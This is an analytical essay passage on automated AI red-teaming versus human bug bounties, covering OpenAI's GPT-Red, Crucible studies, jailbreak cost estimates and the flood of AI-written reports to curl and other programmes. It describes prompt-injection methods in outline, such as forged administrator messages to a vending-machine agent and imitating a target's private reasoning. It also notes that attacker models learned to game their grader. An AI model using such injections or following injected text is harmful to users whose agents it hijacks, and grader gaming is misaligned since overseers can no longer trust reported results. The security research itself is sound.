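Revising an attack means working out why the last attempt failed and then writing a better one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) tested which agent should do each job, using simulated business software that records whether the harmful action took place. The agent under attack was good at explaining why attacks failed but bad at writing new ones. In each comparison, the target, critic and proposer all ran on the same underlying model, so the result reflects their roles rather than differences between models. This finding probably favours developers, who can examine their own agent's failures in more detail than an outsider can.

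### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red combines guided search with reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection.

In each exercise, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent send a secret key to an outside address, and one place to put its text, which might be an email, part of a web page or a file. It can try a draft on the target, read a record of what the target did, edit the draft and try again. It can also write code to produce many variants. Only the final version counts towards its reward.

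Before training GPT-Red, the researchers used another model to measure how much this feedback helps. One attacker made its attempts in sequence and could learn from each, while the other made the same number of independent attempts. The sequential attacker broke more of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

OpenAI then trained the attacker, GPT-Red, and the defenders against each other, a method known as self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked. A defender earned one when it resisted the attack and finished its user's task, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist an attack, and recovered when the attacker found another. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and intricate attacks appeared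 only later.

The range of defenders mattered. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. When only the attacker learned, it got better at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating others. The researchers therefore used a variety of defenders, including OpenAI's past models. When they trained an early attacker against nine different models, attacks that beat one did not always beat the rest, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

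Automatic checks withheld the reward when GPT-Red changed something that a real attacker couldn't control. But some attackers in the experiments learned to make harmless requests whose normal answers the grader would wrongly count as violations, so people still had to look at what the attacks did.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published run of its kind for safety. Few other companies could afford to repeat it. They can't use GPT-Red itself either, because OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals don't gain its skills, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

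### GPT-Red against human competitors

To compare models with people, the researchers recreated scenarios from the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, which GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They replaced the attacks people had written with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. On average, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target first. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

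The 13% is probably an average over individual attacks. It can't be the share of scenarios in which somebody succeeded, because the competitors as a group broke each model in at least 35% of the scenarios. Competitors could test an attack before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions across all models succeeded. The match with the 13% may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's comparison covers only GPT-5.1.

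If 13% is an average of this kind, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's finished attacks with a typical entry from a typical competitor. The comparison by Nasr and colleagues had the opposite bias, because it compared hundreds of people with one run of a program. Neither study shows how GPT-Red would do against the best few competitors, who produced a large share of the contest's successes.

GPT-Red had other advantages over the human competitors. It had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, probably including GPT-5.1 or its close relatives. The humans knew GPT-5.1 only by a disguised name, had access to it only in the later part of the contest, and divided their time among 13 models.

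These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. They also can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which matched the average human entry with no special training as an attacker and no feedback from its target. A developer that recruits ordinary competitors to write known kinds of prompt injection is therefore paying for work a general-purpose model can already do.

Training still helped on harder tasks. Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, letting each attacker apply lessons from one task to the next. Both progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Each attacker had only three runs, so the exact size of GPT-Red's lead is uncertain.

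### A vending machine and a shared discovery

The most realistic test involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent made by Andon Labs ran the business, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

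GPT-Red achieved all three goals on the real machine, using a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026. The same findings would have made a good bug bounty report. But people had chosen the machine, set the goals and supplied the simulation, so this tested GPT-Red's ability to carry out an attack, not to find a target.

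There is better evidence that programs can invent attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found that it could imitate the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistook the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red found the method independently, when it was still new, and credit another research team with finding it at about the same time.

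This was also the most successful strategy in the late-2025 contest, where Dziemian and colleagues counted it in nearly 14,000 entries. GPT-Red seems to have found on its own the best attack that hundreds of people had found, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only people invent attacks. But this doesn't show that GPT-Red went further than people had, and its underlying model may have been trained on descriptions of similar tricks.

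Wallace and colleagues write in a footnote that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks. We can therefore learn little from its results about the private biology bounties, which pay for universal jailbreaks.

### People with and without scripts

Before GPT-Red, the best-known evidence for automation came from Crucible, a practice site run by Dreadnode. Players try, for example, to make a chatbot reveal a secret. They can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

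The table gives the share of cases in which a player eventually solved a challenge. Each case is one player's whole effort on one challenge. The number of manual cases is an estimate based on the average number of challenges per player.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Purely automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |

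The study compared people who used scripts with people who didn't. A person chose every challenge and decided to automate it, so the 76.9% is not the success rate of a machine working alone.

The players also chose their own methods, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled and more determined than those who didn't. Half of all players made 18 attempts or fewer on the whole site, and 41% never solved anything, so many of the manual failures must have come from visitors who soon gave up. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. The researchers' method of sorting sessions made this problem worse, because it partly measured persistence. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models for less obvious cases.

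The choice of tasks matters too, and its effect is harder to predict. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script, which removes many easy successes from the automated group. Someone who fails by hand and then turns to code is counted in the mixed group. This may be why that group did worse than the purely automated one, although Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two. The same selection makes manual work look fast. Successful manual efforts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

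Players who used automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so their advantage didn't come simply from choosing easier ones. But some of these comparisons rest on very few people. On turtle, one of the hardest challenges, 75% of players with automation succeeded, compared with 8% of those without, and the 75% appears to represent three people out of four. Researchers would have to assign players to a method at random to separate the effect of the scripts from that of the people who wrote them.

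### Models working alone on the same challenges

Dreadnode's next study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 language models working without a person on 70 challenges from Crucible. Each model usually had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run, and received the same instructions and starter code as human players. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs.

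No one seems to have published newer scores. The models in the study are several generations old, so the 61% reflects performance in mid-2025 and does not show what models can do today.

The study is still useful because it shows that people and models had very different results on some tasks. All 12 models failed one challenge that 99 of the 444 people who tried it had solved. Only four of 69 people had solved another challenge, turtle, but three models solved it in one run out of ten. One of those three was an open model that failed nearly everything else. Ranking attackers by average score would have hidden both results.

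Dawson and colleagues also reported that models solved some hard challenges over 5,000 times faster than people. This probably exaggerates the difference, because AIRTBench seems to use the same records as Mulla and colleagues, who timed players from their first attempt to their solution, including any nights and weeks in between.

### What an automated attempt costs

The estimated cost of an automated jailbreak varies widely between models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines parts of known jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend using this toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for all the domains tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it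 was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These amounts exclude the work of designing the toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that they measure difficulty and are not market prices. They are also based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from the early results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the search still benefited greatly from human skill.

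If a $58 automated search can find a way to break a model, its developer has no reason to offer a large prize for the same discovery. A bounty may make more sense for the best-protected models, because the developer pays it only if someone finds a flaw, while an automated search can be expensive even when it fails. In AIRTBench, failed runs used nearly six times as much text as successful ones on average. The average run cost between $0.13 and $6.70, depending on the model, but a single failed run could cost as much as $133.

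Human contests are also cheaper than they sound. The prizes in the late-2025 competition came to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success, although these figures exclude the organisers' costs. Most competitors were paid nothing. Automation has a much clearer price advantage over testers who charge by the hour than over a crowd competing for a few prizes.

### Repeating the test

The ability to repeat attacks is a stronger argument for automation than price. A model's responses vary, so a program can run the same attack 100 times to estimate how often it works. If the attack succeeds 15 times, its true success rate is probably between about 8% and 22%. Dziemian and colleagues had so many contest entries that they could test each one only once per model. When they re-ran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed.

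A program can also run the same test on each new version of a model. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on one set of scenarios against every model from GPT-5.3 onwards, so it can compare the success rates directly, though it had also trained those models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. Gray Swan's contests change, so their results can't be compared this way. Gray Swan could hold a contest with fixed rules and scenarios for every release, but the late-2025 event took three weeks, and returning competitors would remember what had worked before.

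OpenAI adds that people can't write attacks in the quantity and variety that training requires. That is probably true, but supplying training examples is a different job from finding an unknown flaw.

Automated testing also reduces people's exposure to disturbing material. When Dheekonda and colleagues attacked one of Meta's models, the harmful answers included detailed self-harm instructions and a manual for stalking. Someone searching for such answers by hand may read hundreds of them, while a program can do the search and leave a person to check a sample. Some exposure remains because automatic graders make mistakes. Automation also doesn't solve the legal problem with sexual images of children, since a company that runs the program may still be producing illegal material.

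### Why each new flaw costs more

Automated testing is cheap to expand because a company can rent more machines. Böhme and Falk studied the effect of adding machines by fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that finding additional flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines.

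Suppose that one machine finds ten flaws in a day, and that each doubling of the number of machines adds one more.

| Machines | Time to find the original ten flaws | Flaws found in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 10 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 11 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 12 |
| 32 | 45 minutes | 15 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 minutes | 20 |

If a machine costs $10 a day, finding the eleventh flaw costs an extra $10. Finding the twentieth costs an extra $5,120, because the company must double its machines from 512 to 1,024. Those 1,024 machines are excellent value for a company that only wants to check quickly whether old flaws have returned.

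This fits Brady and colleagues' theory that each doubling of tries uncovers about the same number of new flaws, because the remaining ones are rarer. After *t* tries, the total found is roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *t*, where *a* and *b* depend on the software and the fuzzer. In the table, *b* is 1.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the rule with a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 machines stop finding bugs. Google then uses 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, and finds five more critical bugs in a month. Once it has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and might find fewer.

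The researchers simulated the extra machines instead of renting them. They recorded when each fuzzer made its discoveries and divided those times by two, four or more. This assumes that machines can share their results instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so finding a new flaw would actually cost more.

### Whether the rule holds for attackers that learn

The rule describes one fuzzer running for longer. But an attacker that learns from one success may then need only 100 tries to find an attack that would have taken a million random ones. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-Red's costs follow the same curve.

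Automated testing that learns only a little from its results still runs into diminishing returns, however. The fuzzers that Böhme and Falk studied already build on inputs that reached new code, yet the computing power they needed to find more bugs still rose exponentially. The guided search in the study by Nasr and colleagues also learned from its results, but it usually stopped improving within the first quarter of its queries.

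GPT-Red learns more deeply, because training changes the kinds of attack it is likely to propose. The benefit showed on the data-theft tasks, where it kept making progress after GPT-5.5 had stalled. Training may have raised both *a* and *b* in the formula. If so, the same money would find more flaws, but the cost of each further flaw still wouldn't be constant. Some of the cost also moves from searching to training, and it's unclear how much extra training GPT-Red would need for each further improvement.

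In the human contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing down. This may still fit the rule, because they counted successful attacks, and a competitor who adapts one good template to many scenarios can keep adding successes without finding another weakness. The counts for some models jumped when someone discovered a template that worked widely, as one would expect if new ideas were rare and reuse was easy.

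AI products also change more than the programs in the fuzzing experiments did. Retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool may introduce easy flaws that a few machines can find quickly. An automated attacker should therefore be most useful just after a change. If the product stays the same, the easy flaws run out and the exponential rule becomes more of a problem.

To find out whether the rule applies to learning attackers, researchers would need to keep the target fixed, double the attacker's computing power several times and count the distinct weaknesses it finds. OpenAI's main results don't show whether it does, because they count how many scenarios from a fixed list GPT-Red broke, and an attacker could break 84% of them using anywhere from three distinct weaknesses to 30.

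## The case against open bounties

Anyone with a language model can now search software for flaws and produce a polished report within minutes, but the recipient still has to check whether the report is true. Critics of open bounties conclude that offering to pay anyone can create more work than the findings justify. In 2026 several well-known programmes closed, paused or restricted entry, and their operators blamed the growing number of reports. Nearly all of these programmes cover ordinary software, and the objection applies to only some kinds of AI bounty.

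### The price of checking

If a company takes *h* hours to check a report and a share *v* of its reports is valid, it spends *h*/*v* hours on triage for each real flaw. At one hour per report, that is four hours if 25% of reports are valid and 20 hours if 5% are. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the company spends $400 per real flaw in the first case and $2,000 in the second, before it pays any reward.

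An hour per report can be an underestimate. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program built into phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion in *The pressure*. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four members of the security team, usually for about 30 minutes each but sometimes for as long as three hours, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. About 5% of reports were valid that year, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours on reports for each real flaw.

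Reporters' incentives suggest why so few reports were valid. Curl paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. Someone who spends four hours on a report and values their time at $30 an hour needs a 24% chance of being right to break even. If a model writes the report for 50 cents, a chance of one in 1,000 is enough. The reward that once attracted careful work now also attracts guesses, and nearly all the time wasted on a wrong guess is the project's.

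A company that scans its own code can run into the same problem. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing all of them, at 30 minutes each, came to $128,000 of an engineer's time, about 400 times the price of the scan. Reviewing only the 1,000 that the scan rated as serious would cost about $36,000 at the same hourly rate, but the company would then be trusting the scan's ratings.

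The formula also leaves out how much each flaw matters. A company might gladly spend 240 hours to learn that strangers can read its customers' mail, but resent spending four hours on a harmless flaw.

### Curl with and without rewards

Curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to the end of January 2026. It uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out over $100,000. Stenberg considered it a success for most of that time. The table shows how the reports changed.

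| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First years of the bounty | Yes | About six a month | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

Stenberg classed about 20% of curl's 2025 submissions as "AI slop", so most of the invalid reports were either written by people or made with AI that was better hidden. The sharp rise in reports to curl was also unusual. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable open-source bounties, such as those for Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

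Stenberg stopped the payments to remove the incentive to invent flaws, and at the same time moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell substantially in February. GitHub's reporting tools were a poor fit, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without offering money. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports then arrived in greater numbers than before and were much better.

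The better quality may not be due to the end of the bounty, because curl also changed its platform twice in the same weeks and AI tools were improving quickly. When Stenberg informally polled other open-source maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects reported the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the change. The poll doesn't rule out that curl's valid rate would have been lower if the bounty had continued.

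The case does show that curl could do without rewards. Under the bounty, it confirmed about one flaw a month. In May 2026, Stenberg expected it to have published 30 that year before the end of June. Some of the people who found them had other reasons to look, since finding flaws in software that billions of people use is good publicity. Engineers at Aisle, which builds AI security tools, have found 35 of curl's published flaws, more than any other group or individual (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*). A small company with an email assistant can't count on outsiders to test its product for free.

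### When the reports are true

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports to curl have been "practically gone" since spring 2026. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some AI help and most accurate. About ten arrived each day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026.

When a larger share of reports is valid, a team spends less time per real flaw, but its queue doesn't get shorter. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for reports and each takes four hours, so it can handle five a week. If ten arrive every week, 65 will be waiting after three months, even if all of them are valid. Better reports can make the queue longer, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. In Stenberg's experience, a report takes hours or days to assess, but confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix.

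Most of that time goes on deciding whether a real bug is also a security flaw. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

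Of these 45 reports, 91% described a real problem and 11% described a security flaw, so the valid rate depends on which of the two counts as valid. Curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. The bugs also tended to be ones that no user had run into. Stenberg found the reports good but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

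Curl can't ignore its minor flaws, because if the project refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Instead, since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess and repair them. Attackers can read these reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw.

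In July 2026 the team had tried refusing all reports. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency followed, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it. The team expected many saved-up reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week, and one was a confirmed flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August 2026. The relief didn't last, as the team received ten reports a day in October.

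### The pauses at the Internet Bug Bounty and Google

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into and HackerOne runs, had financed curl's rewards for years, but it stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to support repairs. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between discovering flaws and fixing them, which suggests that valid reports were at least part of the problem.

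The pause also ended rewards at projects that hadn't chosen to stop paying them. Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, is a volunteer project with no bounty budget of its own. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. The company cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code, and has promised an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty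 Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Google's complaint seems to conflict with Stenberg's remark, three weeks later, that false reports had almost vanished. Google may have kept receiving them because it still paid up to $31,337 for a flaw, which made even an unlikely report worth sending. The two may also count false reports differently. When Google tightened the same programme's rules in March, it complained of both invented flaws and real bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google may class many of those real bugs as invalid, where curl would class them as ordinary bugs.

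The March rules required stronger proof that a flaw was real, but Google still froze the programme seven months later. Either the requirement didn't discourage enough people or models could by then produce something that looked like proof. Stenberg has noticed that a working demonstration, once the hardest part of a report, now takes "just a prompt or two".

Neither the company nor the fund has given up on paying outsiders in general. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though some individual rewards might fall. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes a change to the Firefox bounty that favours original research over flaws that public tools or Mozilla's own checks already find. The change shifts money towards work that a company can't do cheaply itself.

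### HackerOne's figures on quality

HackerOne receives far more reports than any single project. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, by its co-founder Alex Rice, reports that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, a similar share to before, but 32% of the valid ones were of high or critical severity, compared with the usual 26–28%.

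So the flaws had become more serious, while the share of false reports hadn't changed. Valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700, and invalid ones from about 20,000 to 35,000. If each report took an hour to triage, finding a real flaw would still take four hours on average, but the month's reports would take 20,000 more hours than a year earlier. The number of serious flaws would have about doubled.

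These figures suggest that AI hasn't made reports worthless, at least on average. But an average of 25% can include programmes at 5%, so individual maintainers may still be overwhelmed. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in making the flood of reports look large but manageable. In an April 2026 announcement, it used the same numbers to promote a service that checks AI-discovered flaws for its customers.

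### Complaints older than the flood

Bug hunters objected to the terms of their work long before AI began writing bug reports. In *Bounty Everything* (2022), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens described bounties as a kind of gig work in which companies pay for results and workers carry the risk.

Duplicate reports are the clearest example of hunters working unpaid. Suppose five people each spend ten hours finding the same $500 flaw. The company pays only one of them, so the group earns an average of $10 an hour and four of the five earn nothing. The company benefits because it hears of the flaw sooner when more people are searching. AI probably makes duplicates a bigger problem for hunters. Stenberg notes that curl now gets duplicates because several people run the same tools on the same code.

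Earnings are also very uneven. In their early years, the Chrome and Firefox bounties paid most recipients only once, and four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public demonstration received all the money. Hunters have little protection if the terms change. In May 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty cut its reward for a medium-severity flaw from $1,843 to $297.

Defenders of bounties can reply that participation is voluntary and that people also hunt bugs to learn, to build a reputation or for fun. That is a fair answer for someone with a salary elsewhere, but less convincing for people who depend on the income. It also doesn't address the objection of Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's bounties and Hack the Pentagon. She has long argued that companies use bounties as a substitute for security staff, when they should first hire people who can prevent flaws and deal with reports.

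The recent floods of reports support her, because a bounty without enough staff to check reports just collects them. Curl's finances show how little of the money can reach the people who do the checking. The person who found a flaw received about $1,220, while the project received 20% of the fund's money for each flaw, or perhaps $250 to $300 on average. Each real flaw took 30 to 240 hours of triage in 2025, so that comes to about $1 to $10 an hour for the security team, most of whom don't work on curl full-time.

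### Proposed reforms

Most reforms aim to reduce false reports, and one option is for platforms to require a record of good ones. HackerOne's Signal score is based on how a person's earlier reports turned out, and a programme can set a minimum score. Node.js introduced a minimum in early 2026, after more than 30 reports in a month had overwhelmed its team. People below the minimum can still send a few reports, so some false ones can still get through. Stenberg pointed out a problem with reputation scores in general, which is that someone with a bad record can open a new account the following week.

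A refundable deposit would work on new accounts too. Suppose a reporter pays $20, and a valid report earns $500 and the deposit back. Ignoring the time spent writing it, a report makes money on average only if its chance of success is above 20/520, or about 4%. The deposit would hardly deter an expert with a 50% chance, while someone sending hundreds of guesses would lose money. Curl considered charging a fee but decided against it, because international payments and disputes would create more work and some people who had found real flaws would stay away. A deposit would also give a company a financial reason to reject reports, unless a third party kept the money. None of the programmes described here has tried a deposit, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

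AI can also do some of the triage. If five of 100 reports are true, a filter that removes 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones leaves 19 false reports and, on average, 4.5 true ones. At an hour per report, the review time for each real flaw found falls from 20 hours to about five, but the company misses an average of one real flaw in every 200 reports. Whether the time saved justifies missing a flaw depends on how serious that flaw is.

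Current models seem better at checking whether a bug exists than at judging its importance. The Anthropic scanner was right that a problem existed in 41 of 45 cases, but the curl team agreed with only five of its security verdicts. A filter with the same weakness would remove invented flaws, which curl now rarely receives, but let through the ordinary bugs that take up the team's time. Stenberg thinks human reporters aren't good at telling ordinary bugs from security flaws either.

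Other programmes want to pay for repairs. Google has directed researchers from its frozen bounty to a separate scheme that rewards security improvements, and *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) asks reporters to include a patch. A tested patch is easier to check than a claim. Curl runs about 200 automated jobs on any proposed change to its code, and nobody needs to look at the change until it passes. But a patch doesn't settle whether the bug is a vulnerability, and curl's team spends its time deciding that. The patches in Anthropic's reports were occasionally almost right, but more often people had to write the repair themselves.

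The best results at curl came from close cooperation with a known team. Aisle's engineers used AI tools but checked the output, and Stenberg praised their findings as detailed and accurate. In Anthropic's automated email, 11% of the reported flaws were confirmed. Human checking may not explain the whole difference, since Aisle started about a year earlier, when curl had more flaws left to find and looser standards for what counted as a flaw. Still, a company that could learn of 35 flaws from one careful team has less reason to sort through reports from hundreds of strangers.

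### What newcomers lose

GitHub's July 2026 reform combines a minimum Signal score with an invitation-only tier. The private programme pays much more, and people can join it after finding enough flaws in the public one (GitHub, 2026). The last column of the table, calculated from GitHub's rates, shows how much less a newcomer earns for her qualifying flaws than a member would have for the same ones.

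| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Flaws needed to qualify | Pay a newcomer forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $20,000 or more |

GitHub says it wants people to earn more by submitting better reports, not more of them. Yet people give up the least pay on their way into the private tier if they qualify by collecting seven minor flaws. Someone who finds a critical flaw on her first attempt gets a third of what a member of that tier would, though her work is just as useful to GitHub.

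The limit on trial reports also affects honest beginners. HackerOne allows people below the threshold up to four trial reports. If each report has the platform's average 25% chance of being valid, about 32% of beginners will use all four without success (0.75 to the fourth power). Beginners probably do worse than average, and at a 15% chance the figure rises to 52%. Many of them would never have found anything important. But when Google raised its rewards, the most valuable extra bugs came largely from productive newcomers, and a programme that turns people away early can't identify which of them would have found such bugs.

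GitHub's rules still give newcomers a way to take part, unlike a programme that invites only people its organisers already know. It's too soon to say whether the rules work. A fair assessment would compare the number of valid reports from first-time participants before and after the change, and include the hours GitHub saved.

### How much of this applies to AI products

The figures on false reports and triage time come from ordinary software, including those for AI-written reports. There is much less evidence about bounties for AI products. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 1,121 programmes that either include AI in their scope or have received a valid report about it, up 270%, and says valid AI reports grew by 210%. Those numbers show growing interest, but they leave out invalid reports, which are the ones that waste people's time.

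Google's bounty for AI products is separate from the one it froze, and OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Both decisions suggest that the companies still find outside reports worth handling. They may have more staff than curl, or receive fewer false reports because outsiders can't download a hosted model's code and scan it.

An AI bounty's vulnerability to a flood of entries depends mostly on whether software can check them. In Anthropic's public demonstration, an automated grader judged the answers, so staff didn't have to read every failed attempt. The company had also decided in advance which questions mattered, avoiding the arguments over severity that take up so much of curl's time. Software can also check prompt injections with a fixed goal, such as making an assistant send a particular file to a stranger, by detecting whether the file arrives.

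A bounty for any harmful or biased answer would be much harder to protect from bad reports. Models can produce endless doubtful answers, and a person has to judge how serious and how new each one is. It could easily attract more reports than curl's bounty did, with no automated test to reject the bad ones.

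## Do many people see more than many copies of one model?

A company that doesn't want to sort through strangers' reports could run an automated attacker a thousand times instead. How much it loses by doing so depends on how similar the runs are. If every copy of a model overlooks the same flaws, the thousandth run will find little that the first missed, and a crowd of weaker testers who overlook different things may do better.

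### What a crowd gains from numbers alone

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a crowd. If *n* testers each have an independent chance *p* of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For fifty testers with a 5% chance each, that is about 92%. A program that succeeds 69% of the time would look worse than this crowd, although it is nearly 14 times as likely to succeed as any one member.

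Comparing the contestants' combined 100% with the search's 69% in the study by Nasr and colleagues raises the same problem. If each run of the search had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would together break 90% of them and five would break 99.7%.

Independence matters as much for people as for programs. At the opposite extreme from independence, everyone can break the same 5% of scenarios and nobody can break the rest, so a crowd of fifty succeeds 5% of the time, just as one person does.

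### Chance failures and blind spots

An attacker may fail on a scenario because it started with unpromising ideas and would do better on another try. Or it may have a blind spot and never produce the kind of attack that would work. The table shows three hypothetical attackers that each break 69% of scenarios in one run.

| Why the attacker fails | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
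| Chance only | 69% | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Blind spots in 15% of scenarios, chance in the others | 69% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Blind spots only | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

One run isn't enough to tell these attackers apart. The search by Nasr and colleagues varies between runs, so the last row is unlikely to describe it, but it could still have a ceiling well below 100%.

To find the ceiling on what repeated runs of one attacker can break, researchers could fix a set of scenarios and compare 20 fresh runs of that attacker, one run each of 20 attackers built on different models, and 20 people chosen at random from a contest. Each group would have the same budget, and the people would work without language models. The researchers would record which scenarios each run or person broke and plot how each group's total grew. If the repeated attacker levelled off while another group kept breaking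 new scenarios, the repeated attacker would probably have blind spots. This wouldn't be certain, because an attacker that fails 20 times in a row may still have up to a 14% chance of success per run (at 95% confidence). Any scenario that resisted all 20 runs would therefore need more runs.

No study described here includes all three groups, but *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a version of the repeated runs on ordinary software. The system uses rules drawn from past flaws to find suspicious places in a program, and a language model then judges each place. The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings. The scans reported 243 different places, 56 of them in every scan and 55 in only one. A typical scan reported about 55% of the 243 places, and five scans together about 86%.

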